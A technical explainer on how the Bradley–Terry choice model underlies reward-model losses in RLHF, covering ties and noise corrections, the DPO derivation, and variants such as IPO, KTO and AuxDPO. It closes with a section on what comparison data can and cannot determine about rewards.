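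In the simplest model of this kind, the score is a weighted sum of attributes. If x_i lists the attributes of option i and w lists the weights, then

P(i beats j) = σ(w · (x_i − x_j)).

This is logistic regression on the differences between the two options' attributes.

### From search results to robots

In 2005, Chris Burges and colleagues at Microsoft Research replaced the weighted sum with a neural network in RankNet, a system for ranking search results. The network took features describing a query and a document and produced a score. In training, they took two documents for the same query and used σ of the score difference as the probability that the first should rank higher. Apart from the inputs, this is how developers train reward models today. Stiennon and colleagues trace their reward modeling to RankNet's field, learning to rank, where researchers had trained on explicit judgments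 and on users' clicks.

At the same conference in 2005, Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani presented a method that used Thurstone's Case V instead of the logistic curve. They replaced the neural network with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over possible score functions, which estimates each score and how uncertain that estimate is. The time the standard calculations take grows with the cube of the number of items, so the method is slow on large datasets.

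Reinforcement learning researchers had a harder problem, because the behaviour they wanted people to judge changes as the agent learns. From 2011, Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag developed methods that learn from a person's preferences between an agent's attempts at a task. Christiano and colleagues followed the same basic approach in 2017. By their account, the earlier work covered small discrete problems and continuous ones with four degrees of freedom, and assumed that reward was a linear function of hand-coded features. Christiano's group replaced those features with a deep network, and asked people to compare short clips instead of the whole runs Akrour's group had used. Using clips required roughly 100 times as many comparisons but less than ten times as much human time.

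### Scoring a clip of behaviour

The network in Christiano and colleagues' system predicts a reward r for each step of a clip, from what the agent observed and what it did. The clip's score R is the sum of these predictions, and the probability that a rater prefers clip 1 is

P(clip 1 beats clip 2) = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)).

The paper attributes this formula to Bradley and Terry and describes it as a special case of the Luce–Shepard choice rule. The Luce–Shepard rule is Luce's rule from the previous section, also credited to the psychologist Roger Shepard, who in 1957 related generalisation between stimuli to their distance in a psychological space.

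Suppose the network predicts rewards of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for the three steps of one clip, and 0.1, 0.4 and 0 for the three steps of another. The totals are 1.0 and 0.5, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first clip is 62.2 percent. If the rater does prefer it, the verdict doesn't show which step was decisive, so training raises the predicted reward for every step of the first clip and lowers it for every step of the second. The network can learn which steps matter only from many comparisons in which good and bad steps occur in different combinations.

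Adding up rewards also assumes that raters judge a clip by its total reward, an assumption that later researchers disputed. Christiano and colleagues mention one alternative, giving some moments less weight than others.

Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. With very short clips, raters spent much of their time working out what was happening. The researchers chose the shortest length at which judging time was roughly proportional to clip length.

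Raters could also call two clips equally good or say that they couldn't compare them. The researchers counted a tie as half a win for each clip and discarded the comparisons that raters couldn't make.

They made one change to the choice model itself. They assumed that a rater answers at random 10 percent of the time, so the probability became

0.9 · σ(R₁ − R₂) + 0.05.

Under plain Bradley–Terry, the chance of a wrong answer shrinks towards zero as the reward gap grows. Christiano and colleagues argued that people make some mistakes at a constant rate, however obvious the right answer is. In their formula, the probability of an error never falls below 5 percent.

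The results showed that a network could learn a usable reward from few comparisons. With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward in simulated robot tasks. With 900, collected in less than an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which the researchers had no reward function.

### Deriving the loss

With language models, the whole response usually gets one score, so there is nothing to add up. If a rater chooses response y_c over y_r for a prompt x, the Bradley–Terry probability of that choice is σ(Δ), where Δ is the score gap r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r).

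If the verdicts are independent, maximum likelihood maximises the sum of log σ(Δ) over all the comparisons, just as it did earlier for a single pair. Machine learning conventionally minimises a loss, so researchers reverse the sign. Dividing by the number of comparisons N then gives

loss = −(1/N) · Σ log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

For a single comparison the loss is −log σ(Δ), which some papers write as log(1 + e^(−Δ)). It is 0.693 when the two scores are equal. It falls towards zero as the chosen response's score rises above the other score, and grows almost linearly as the chosen response's score drops further below it.

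The slope of log σ(Δ) is 1 − σ(Δ). Writing θ for the network's parameters and ∇ for the gradient with respect to them, the chain rule gives

∇loss = −(1 − σ(Δ)) · [∇r(x, y_c) − ∇r(x, y_r)].

The bracket is the direction in which the gap widens fastest. The factor in front of it, the gradient weight, is the probability the network assigned to the verdict the rater rejected. A verdict therefore changes the network very little if the network predicted it confidently, and more as its predicted probability falls.

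Suppose the network currently gives response A a score of 1.0 and response B 0.5. The table shows what happens if the rater prefers A and if the rater prefers B. The last two rows show the result of applying a step of size 1 directly to the scores.

| | Rater prefers A | Rater prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, chosen minus rejected | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Predicted probability of the verdict | 0.622 | 0.378 |
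| Loss | 0.474 | 0.974 |
| Gradient weight | 0.378 | 0.622 |
| A's score after the step | 1.378 | 0.378 |
| B's score after the step | 0.122 | 1.122 |

This is the Elo update from the previous section in different units, except that the step changes the network's parameters rather than changing the two scores directly.

The gradient weight shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero. If raters judge the same pair many times and disagree, the loss is lowest when the gap equals the log-odds of their choices. But raters judge most pairs in a dataset only once, and a large network can keep reducing its loss by memorising the verdicts, including careless ones. Lambert says this is why developers usually train reward models for a single pass through the data.

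### Best of four, pairs and rankings

OpenAI researchers brought the method to language models in three papers that used the choice model in different ways. The first was *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The table compares the three with the robot and Atari work.

| Paper | Material | What the rater gave | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues (2017) | Clips of robots and games | Better of two, or a tie | Pairwise, with 10 percent random answers |
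| Ziegler and colleagues (2019) | Story continuations and summaries | Best of four | Four-way softmax |
| Stiennon and colleagues (2020) | Summaries | Better of two | −log σ(Δ) |
| Ouyang and colleagues (2022) | Answers to varied prompts | Ranking of four to nine | −log σ(Δ), averaged over 6 to 36 pairs |

Ziegler and colleagues tuned a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They showed raters four options at a time because reading the prompt takes effort, and four options spread that effort further than two. Their loss is the negative logarithm of Luce's rule for a set of four:

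loss = −log [e^(r_b) / Σ_i e^(r_i)],

where b is the option that the rater picked. The formula as printed in the paper has no minus sign, which must be a slip, since minimising it would lower the score of the preferred option.

If the four scores are 1.0, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, Luce's rule predicts that the rater will pick the first option 45.5 percent of the time. If the rater does so, the loss is 0.787, and the gradient pushes the winner's score up with a weight of 0.545. It pushes the three losers' scores down by the same total, divided according to their predicted chances of winning (0.276, 0.167 and 0.102), so the highest-scoring loser gets the largest push. This loss assumes that Luce's rule holds for sets of four, but similar options can violate it.

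For continuing stories in a positive or vivid style, 5,000 choices were enough to train a model whose text raters preferred to the untuned model's 86 percent of the time. Summarization went less well, and after 60,000 choices the models were what the paper calls "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the source. One explanation in the paper is that some raters checked for copying as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. A likelihood loss cannot correct for this, because it measures only how well the scores predict raters' choices, whatever the reasons behind them.

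The verdicts were also noisy. When the paper's authors made four-way choices themselves, they agreed with one another about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. They agreed with the hired raters only 38 percent of the time on sentiment and 46 percent on summaries of Reddit posts.

Stiennon and colleagues went back to pairs, with the plain loss −log σ(Δ). They worked more closely with the raters, giving them detailed instructions and regular feedback and answering their questions in a shared chat room. Raters then agreed with researchers on 77 percent of comparisons. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because guessing is right half the time on a pair.

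The two papers also set the arbitrary zero point differently. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the summaries written by Reddit users averaged zero, which leaves the gaps between scores unchanged. Ziegler and colleagues set the mean to zero and also rescaled the scores to a variance of 1. After rescaling, a gap of 1 is one standard deviation, so the gap between two scores no longer equals the log-odds of a rater's choice. Rescaling also affects the next stage of training, because dividing all the scores by 2 has the same effect on the tuned policy as doubling the KL weight β.

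Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings and split them into pairs. At first they shuffled all the pairs together, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. Each of nine ranked responses appears in eight pairs, so one pass could use the same response for eight separate updates. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses. The network then processes each response once per pass, and a prompt with 36 pairs has no more weight than a prompt with six.

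Splitting a ranking into pairs only approximates its probability under Plackett–Luce. In the example from the previous section, where A, B and C have strengths in the ratio 9 : 3 : 1, Plackett–Luce gives the ranking A, B, C a probability of 51.9 percent. Multiplying the three pairwise probabilities gives 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.9, or 50.6 percent. The numbers are close, but the pairwise method also assigns a total probability of 11.25 percent to circular results, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which no ranking can contain.

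The shortcut still estimates the right scores if raters follow Plackett–Luce, because each pair on its own then follows Bradley–Terry. But it wrongly treats the 36 comparisons from one ranking as independent. The alternative is to use the Plackett–Luce probability of the whole ranking as the likelihood, and Lambert notes that the Starling developers did this.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested how well reward models predict the choices of new raters. They divided their raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6 percent of the new raters' choices, compared with 72.4 percent for raters in the training groups.

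The raters agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, but a model could predict their choices more accurately than that. If every pair were equally hard, each rater would pick the more popular response 83.6 percent of the time, and a perfect model would match that rate. If some pairs were unanimous and the rest were coin tosses, a perfect model would reach only 72.6 percent. The agreement rate alone therefore doesn't determine how much the reward model could have improved.

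### Margins, ties and careless answers

The standard loss treats a slight preference and a strong one alike. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, used raters' judgments of strength to set a margin m:

loss = −log σ(Δ − m).

In Lambert's example, the chosen response has a grade of 5 and the rejected one a grade of 2, so the margin is 3. If the reward model's scores for the two differ by 0.5, the gradient weight is 0.924, compared with 0.378 without the margin. The weight is still one half when the score gap reaches 3, so training continues to widen the gap.

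The margin can be read as a threshold in a choice model. If the noise in a comparison is logistic, σ(Δ − m) is the probability that the noisy difference between two responses is more than m. A rater would then say "much better" when the difference passes a high threshold and "slightly better" when it passes a low one. But "slightly better" also implies that the difference was below the high threshold, and the margin loss doesn't use that information.

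Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as the models and data grew. According to Lambert, no modification of the standard loss has become an accepted best practice.

Researchers continue to propose new ones. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, trained reward models for chatbots that play fictional characters, and replaced the raters' grades with a margin that the network calculates. A reward model built on a language model can still estimate how probable a text is. Their margin is

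m = (language-modeling loss on the rejected response) − (language-modeling loss on the chosen response).

The margin is positive when the network assigns the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, and negative when it assigns a lower probability. With a score gap of 0.5, a margin of 2 raises the gradient weight to 0.818, and a margin of −2 lowers it to 0.076. Training therefore concentrates on verdicts that agree with the network's estimate of what the character would say.

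That should help when the disagreements are raters' mistakes, but it will also suppress correct verdicts to which the network assigns a low probability. The language-modeling loss in the paper's formula is also a sum over all the words, so a rejected response can get a large margin just because it is long. Fang and colleagues report that their model ranks responses 13 percent better than a standard Bradley–Terry model, but they measured this themselves in a narrow field. Their method also adds training pairs that the reward model selects, so the margin may not account for all of the improvement.

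Statisticians had applied the threshold idea to ties long before. In 1967 P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper proposed that a judge declares a winner only if the noisy difference is large enough. With strengths v_A and v_B,

P(A beats B) = v_A / (v_A + θ·v_B),

where θ is at least 1. This equals σ(Δ − ln θ), the same expression as in the margin loss, and the probability that neither option wins is the probability of a tie. Springall used this model for the gels.

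Roger Davidson proposed an alternative in 1970. It treats a tie as a third outcome, with strength ν·√(v_A·v_B), alongside v_A and v_B in Luce's rule. The parameter ν sets how common ties are. To compare the two models, we can set θ = 2 and ν = 1, so that a third of comparisons between equally good options end in ties in both. If A's score is then 0.5 higher than B's, the models make the following predictions.

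| | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper | 45.2% | 31.5% | 23.3% |
| Davidson | 41.9% | 32.6% | 25.4% |

In Davidson's model, the odds of A winning rather than B remain e^0.5, or 1.65 to 1, as they would be without ties. In Rao and Kupper's model, they rise to 1.94 to 1. A developer who discards ties and fits Bradley–Terry to the remaining verdicts would therefore estimate the gap correctly if Davidson's model were true, but overestimate it if Rao and Kupper's were.

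Christiano and colleagues kept ties in their data and counted each one as half a win for each clip. This pulls the two clips' scores together, and when ties are very rare, it has the same effect on the scores as Davidson's model. In the Atari experiments where a program replaced the raters, two clips often tied because both had a reward of zero. The researchers found that these ties still gave the network significant information, as long as they weren't too common.

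Careless answers need a different correction, and two are common. Christiano and colleagues changed the choice model by assuming that 10 percent of answers are random, so a verdict can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the scores. Label smoothing changes the label instead. With 5 percent smoothing, each verdict counts as 95 percent of a win for the chosen response and 5 percent for the rejected one. Both corrections imply that about one obvious verdict in 20 will be wrong, but they affect training differently. The table gives the gradient weight for three score gaps.

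| Loss | Gap of −5 | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.993 | 0.378 | 0.007 |
| Margin of 3 | 1.000 | 0.924 | 0.119 |
| 10 percent random answers | 0.107 | 0.347 | 0.006 |
| 5 percent label smoothing | 0.943 | 0.328 | −0.043 |

A gap of −5 means that the rater chose a response the network scores far below the other. The standard loss gives this choice nearly the largest possible weight. Allowing for random answers cuts the weight by about nine-tenths, because a random answer is then the more likely explanation. Label smoothing barely changes this weight, but it keeps score gaps from growing without limit, because the weight turns negative once the gap passes 2.94, the log-odds of 95 percent. Neither correction helps with mistakes that raters share, such as a common preference for longer answers, because these mistakes look like real preferences in the data.

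### Where developers still use the loss

The September 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook still describes the Bradley–Terry reward model as the most common kind and says that most preference tuning relies on such models. Lambert also warns that leading companies often keep their newest methods private, so these claims are better evidence about published recipes than about the most advanced commercial models.

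Developers have moved away from this loss most on tasks with checkable answers. When a program can test the code or compare the answer with a known solution, the result can serve as the reward, and developers need neither raters nor a choice model.

Some developers train a network to predict the result of the check instead. Lambert distinguishes outcome reward models, which estimate whether a solution will end in the right answer, from process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning. Both usually learn from labels on individual solutions. An outcome reward model still uses the logistic curve, but applies it to one score instead of the difference between two. A score of 0 therefore has a fixed meaning, a predicted 50 percent chance that the solution is correct.

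Rubrics extend this approach to tasks that no program can check. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, such as whether a medical answer mentions a dangerous side effect. An AI judge marks the response against each criterion, and the marks add up to a reward. The rubric's writer sets the weight of each criterion, whereas a reward model learns such weights from raters' choices.

A more direct rival is the generative judge, a language model that reads two responses, writes a critique and picks the better one. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says that most developers of these judges now train them by reinforcement learning on preference data. The judge gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the rater's and 0 if it doesn't.

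This method uses the same comparisons as a reward model but drops the choice model. Suppose 55 percent of raters prefer A. A judge that always answers A will get an average reward of 0.55, while one that answers A 55 percent of the time will get 0.505. Training therefore favours always answering A, and would do the same if 95 percent of raters preferred A. Bradley–Terry would assign the two cases different score gaps, 0.20 and 2.94. Lambert makes the underlying point about the standard loss, which is that maximising the average probability of the verdicts differs from maximising their average log probability, and only the second is maximum likelihood.

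Wang and colleagues identify another weakness, which is that a judge with two options can be right by luck, whereas a wrong argument seldom leads to the right answer to a hard mathematics problem. They used another AI model, whose accuracy they had checked on only 49 examples, to compare judges' critiques with critiques written by people. Many correct verdicts rested on flawed critiques. The rate was 26 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both since replaced by newer models, and 44 percent for a specialised judge with 7 billion parameters. Adding a reward for critiques that resembled the human ones made two small judges more accurate than the verdict reward alone did.

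The evidence is mixed on whether generative judges are better than ordinary reward models. Wang and colleagues say they are more robust and accurate because they reason before they decide. Lambert says they tend to trail existing reward models on tests designed for reward models.

Many developers also use a generative judge in place of a human rater. The judge compares the responses, and its choices become the chosen and rejected labels in a preference dataset. A reward model trained on those labels still minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

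## How direct preference optimization puts the choice model inside the policy

Direct preference optimization (DPO) keeps the reward model's loss, −log σ(Δ), but calculates the score gap Δ from the probabilities that the policy itself gives the two responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) because they found RLHF complex and often unstable. They showed that, under certain assumptions, DPO has the same optimal policy as RLHF.

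### From scores to a policy and back

For each prompt x, RLHF looks for the policy that maximises the average score minus the KL penalty:

Σ_y π(y|x) · [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))].

This problem has an exact solution,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy starts from the reference policy's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's score.

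To see why no other policy does better, solve the formula for the score:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Putting this expression into the original objective reduces it to

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*.

Nobody can calculate π* directly for a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues used the formula for the score instead. It expresses any score as β times a log-ratio of two policies, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Under Bradley–Terry, a rater's choice depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the constant cancels. Replacing π* with the policy in training gives the DPO loss:

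loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] − β log[π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)] ),

where y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. The expression inside σ is the gap Δ, and each of its two terms is the implicit reward of a response. A developer needs only four probabilities to compute the loss, two from the policy and two from the reference policy.

At the start of training the two policies are identical, so the gap is 0. Suppose training then doubles the chosen response's probability and halves the rejected one's. The ratio between them has grown fourfold. With β at 0.1, the paper's default, the gap is 0.1 × ln 4, or 0.14, so the policy predicts the rater's verdict with a probability of only 53.5 percent. The gradient is

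∇loss = −β(1 − σ(Δ)) · [∇log π(y_c|x) − ∇log π(y_r|x)].

The factor 1 − σ(Δ) is the gradient weight from the previous section.

### What the cancellation requires

The derivation uses the choice model in only one step, where β log Z(x) cancels. That step works for any model in which adding the same number to every score for a prompt leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Thurstone's Case V qualifies, and using it only requires replacing σ(Δ) with Φ(Δ/√2). The model that allows for random answers and the two models of ties also qualify.

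The constant in the score does not cancel in a model of grades or pass–fail labels. If a rater accepts a response with probability σ(r(x, y)), there is no second score to subtract that would remove the constant.

The same step works for rankings, because the Plackett–Luce model doesn't change when every strength is multiplied by the same number. If y_1 to y_K are the responses from best to worst, and s_k is the implicit reward of y_k, the loss is

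loss = −Σ_{k=1}^{K} log [ e^(s_k) / Σ_{j=k}^{K} e^(s_j) ].

With two responses, this reduces to the pairwise loss. Keeping only the first term gives a loss for a single choice from a larger set.

The loss constrains only the ratio between the probabilities of the responses in the data. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that both responses can lose probability while their ratio moves in the right direction. If the chosen response falls from 2 percent to 1 percent and the rejected one from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, the loss decreases. But 2.9 percent of the policy's probability has moved to responses that no rater compared, and these may be worse than either.

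Two-stage RLHF scores and penalises such responses as the policy generates them. In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not during training, and give this as a reason why DPO overfits more easily.

### How a preference becomes a near certainty

Suppose 90 percent of raters prefer response A to response B. Under Bradley–Terry, A's score is higher by ln 9, or about 2.20. The formula for π* then determines how the odds between the two responses change:

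π*(A|x) / π*(B|x) = [π_ref(A|x) / π_ref(B|x)] · e^(ln 9 / β).

With β at 0.1, the last factor is 9 to the power 10, about 3.5 billion. If the reference policy was equally likely to produce either response, the tuned policy will produce A about 3.5 billion times as often as B. This ratio is the exact optimum for both RLHF and DPO.

Real training usually stops far short of the optimum, but even reaching it can require only a modest change to each token (a word or part of a word). Language models produce text one token at a time, and a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If A is 100 tokens long, raising each token's probability by about 25 percent multiplies A's probability by 3.5 billion, provided each is low enough to rise that much.

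Weaker preferences also grow. With β at 0.1 and equal starting odds, a 60 percent preference for A becomes a 98.3 percent share, and a 55 percent preference becomes 88.1 percent.

Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse. Raheja and Pochhi state the result for training with no KL penalty, where the best policy always gives the highest-scoring response. The example shows that a penalty of ordinary strength can lead to nearly the same outcome. With β raised to 1, training would multiply the odds of A by 9 instead of 3.5 billion, so a policy that started with equal odds would produce A 90 percent of the time. If the reference policy favoured B by 4 to 1, the tuned policy would favour A by 9 to 4 and produce it only 69 percent of the time.

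Xiao and colleagues propose preference matching regularization, a change to the penalty that makes the policy's probabilities reproduce the raters' preferences. The algebra above shows what such a penalty can look like. If the penalty on a response is simply log π(y|x), with no reference policy, the best policy is

π(y|x) = e^(r(x,y)) / Σ_y′ e^(r(x,y′)).

This is Luce's rule applied to every possible response, and it gives A nine times the probability of B whatever the starting odds.

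Dropping the reference policy has a serious drawback, though. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about e^1082 strings of 100 tokens, and almost all of them are nonsense. To keep nonsense from taking most of the probability, the reward model would have to score it roughly a thousand points below good answers, and it could not learn a gap that large from raters' comparisons. Xiao and colleagues also develop a conditional version of preference matching.

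Whether matching is desirable depends on why 10 percent of raters chose B. If B suits a minority of users, a policy that never produces it fails them. Raheja and Pochhi report that collapse most harms groups underrepresented in the data. If those raters were careless, matching would make the policy repeat their mistakes 10 percent of the time.

### Unanimous verdicts and IPO

When all the verdicts on a pair agree, no finite gap fits best, as in the earlier case of 100 wins out of 100. In 2023 Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues objected that this makes DPO's KL penalty ineffective. Raising β from 0.1 to 10 makes the log-ratio required for a finite gap a hundred times smaller, but an infinite gap requires an infinite log-ratio at any β, so the loss still pushes the rejected response's probability towards zero.

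Most pairs are unanimous because they have only one judgment. Even when three raters judge a pair on which 80 percent of people prefer A, all three agree 52 percent of the time.

A reward model has the same flaw in principle, but training it for a single pass through the data keeps its scores finite, and a separate stage then trains the policy on those scores with a KL penalty. DPO combines reward fitting and KL-penalized policy training in a single loss, so stopping early also determines how far the policy moves.

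Azar's group proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), which gives the gap a target. As Raheja and Pochhi write it, the loss is

loss = (Δ − 1)²,

where Δ is the same gap as in DPO. Choosing a target other than 1 would be equivalent to rescaling β. Once the gap passes the target, the loss rises again, so even a unanimous pair has a finite solution. If a share p of raters prefers A, the average loss is lowest at a gap of 2p − 1. IPO's gap therefore follows the win rate itself, where DPO's follows the log-odds. The table gives the solutions for a single pair with β at 0.1.

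| Raters who prefer A | DPO gap | DPO multiplies A's odds by | IPO gap | IPO multiplies A's odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 7.4 | 0.10 | 2.7 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 59,049 | 0.50 | 148 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.5 billion | 0.80 | 2,981 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | 1.00 | 22,026 |

IPO makes β effective again, but it doesn't prevent collapse at this setting, where the odds are still 2,981 to 1, far from the raters' 9 to 1.

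IPO also fits Bradley–Terry data less well. For the earlier chain of A, B and C, with win rates of 75, 75 and 90 percent, IPO's targets for the three gaps are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, but the first two gaps must add up to the third. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit is 0.43, 0.43 and 0.87. DPO's gaps of 1.10, 1.10 and 2.20 add up exactly.

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) replaces paired choices with single responses, each labelled desirable or undesirable (Ethayarajh and colleagues, *KTO*, 2024). It aims to maximise the utility of the policy's outputs, whereas DPO maximises the likelihood of the raters' preferences. *MR-Align* (2025), a paper on factual accuracy, describes KTO as still using the log-ratio of policy to reference policy as an implicit reward, but counting each response as a gain or a loss against a baseline. The idea comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's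 account of how people judge risky outcomes relative to a reference point. Because the two kinds of label enter the loss function separately, a developer can have many more of one than the other.

### When DPO and two-stage RLHF differ

The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution over responses. A real network has a fixed number of parameters, and changing the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that when no parameter setting makes the implicit rewards match the true scores, DPO produces the implicit rewards whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

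They constructed an example with three responses in which this goes badly wrong. Relabelled, A has a score of 2, B has 1 and C has 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, so its average score is 1. The policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities for A, B and C are in the ratio

e^(−θ) : e^θ : 1.

The policy can therefore make B more likely relative to C only by making A less likely.

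Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between B and C. Raters prefer B, so DPO raises θ until the gap between B and C matches their preferences. With β at 1, θ ends at 1 and the policy gives A 9 percent, B 67 percent and C 24 percent. A, the best response, has lost most of its probability, and the average score has dropped from 1 to 0.85. More data would not help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited comparisons from raters who follow Bradley–Terry exactly.

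Two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model would move θ the other way, giving A about 66 percent and an average score of 1.42. Its average can't fall below the reference policy's, because leaving the policy unchanged already scores 1 with no penalty.

The failure depends on a lopsided dataset. If A–B and A–C comparisons are equally common, DPO moves in the wrong direction only when B–C comparisons outnumber each of them by more than about 3.6 to 1. Sampling pairs from this reference policy would produce roughly equal numbers of all three comparisons. But developers often add responses from other sources, and few choose the mix of pairs with this problem in mind.

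Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the training data. A penalty restricts these numbers to changes in reward that wouldn't alter the RLHF solution, at least for policies close to the reference policy. In the example, the added numbers can account for the B–C comparisons by raising the rewards of A and B together relative to C, so θ can fit the comparisons between A and B.

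The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. The original model answered 25.4 percent correctly. DPO raised this to 27.1 percent, IPO to 31.7 percent and AuxDPO to 39.3 percent. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, the gap between AuxDPO and DPO was smaller, with AuxDPO scoring 52.0 percent and DPO 46.6 percent. In another test with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, IPO improved accuracy slightly more than AuxDPO did. These results support AuxDPO as an improvement on other direct methods, but they don't show that it reaches the policy two-stage RLHF would find.

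Reward models have limited capacity too. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to tune a 175-billion-parameter policy. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) worked out which method does better when the reward model, the policy or both are too limited. They assumed unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and judged each policy by its true average score minus the KL penalty.

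| | Reward model can represent the true scores | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy cannot | Two-stage RLHF at least as good | Either can be better |

If both networks are too limited but can represent exactly the same set of score differences, the two methods perform equally well. In that case, online DPO, which collects new comparisons of the current policy's responses during training, can outperform both. But when only the policy is too limited, online DPO cannot in general match RLHF. Shi and colleagues always sampled pairs from the reference policy when analyzing standard DPO, so standard DPO can fall short of RLHF even without a lopsided dataset.

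They also argue that the policy is more likely than the reward model to be too limited. A reward model only has to score a finished response, but a policy has to set the probability of each token according to the scores of all the responses that could follow, weighted by how likely the reference policy is to produce them. A simple rule for scoring finished responses can therefore require complicated token probabilities.

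This can also make DPO need more data. Shi and colleagues analysed a task with two-token responses in which only k of d features affect the score of the first token. With n comparisons, they found that the error of a suitable reward model shrinks in proportion to k·log(d)/n, while DPO's error cannot shrink faster than d/n. They cite a finding that between 4.2 and 7.5 percent of the features mattered in one reward model. If 5 percent of 4,096 features matter, k·log(d)/n is smaller than d/n by a factor of about 2.4, ignoring constants. The advantage is modest, and the proof relies on a feature-selection method that is hard to compute. The guarantee for their more practical method is too weak to establish an advantage over DPO at the sample sizes where DPO's limit applies.

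Their experiments used a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 and a dataset about harmful responses. When they froze half of the policy's layers and supplied a perfect reward model, RLHF did better than online DPO. When they trained the whole policy but only the last part of the reward model, online DPO did better. Separately trained reward models also predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards as the number of comparisons fell. These results match the theory, but the researchers imposed the limits themselves, so the experiments don't show how much such limits matter in a large model.

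A larger policy network can reduce this kind of error, but only if the raters' preferences fit some set of scores. In Wills and colleagues' analysis, adding capacity can make the error from a limited network as small as desired, but it does not change the error from preferences that no scores can reproduce.

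## What comparison data can determine about a reward

Suppose that raters follow Bradley–Terry exactly. Even unlimited comparisons would then leave part of the scores undetermined, and real datasets leave much more.

### An arbitrary zero and a unit set by noise

Adding the same number to both scores in a comparison doesn't change the predicted choice probabilities. Raters normally compare responses to the same prompt, so the number can be different for every prompt. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a tax question 3 and 1, and two poems written for another prompt 7 and 6. Scores of 13 and 11 for the tax answers would fit the comparisons equally well, so we can't tell from these comparisons whether the better tax answer is better or worse than the poems.

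Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the best policy for that prompt, so tuning isn't affected. But a developer who discards every response that scores below 5 relies on differences between prompts that no rater judged. Shifting all the scores by one constant, as Ouyang and colleagues did, doesn't put different prompts on a common scale.

The unit of the scale is arbitrary too. Let the choice precision λ measure how steeply the choice probability responds to a difference in utility:

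P(A beats B) = σ(λ · (u_A − u_B)).

Comparisons determine only the difference in reward multiplied by λ, which measures how consistently the judge chooses, so a small difference judged consistently looks the same as a large one judged carelessly. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) sets the noise level to 1 by convention, as the standard reward model loss does implicitly.

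Suppose raters prefer A to B 75 percent of the time, which gives a score gap of 1.10. If the developer gives them more time and they become twice as consistent, A will win 90 percent of the time and the gap will be 2.20, although nobody values A more than before.

Doubling the KL weight β would cancel a uniform doubling of the scores, but a single β can't correct for rater consistency that varies between prompts. For example, raters may agree more about which proof is correct than about which joke is funnier, even if they care equally about both. The score gaps will then be larger for proofs, so tuning will change the policy more on proofs than on jokes.

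### When the scores are finite and unique

In 1957 L. R. Ford Jr. gave the condition under which comparisons determine a single finite set of scores, apart from the arbitrary constant. However we divide the options into two groups, some member of each group must have beaten some member of the other.

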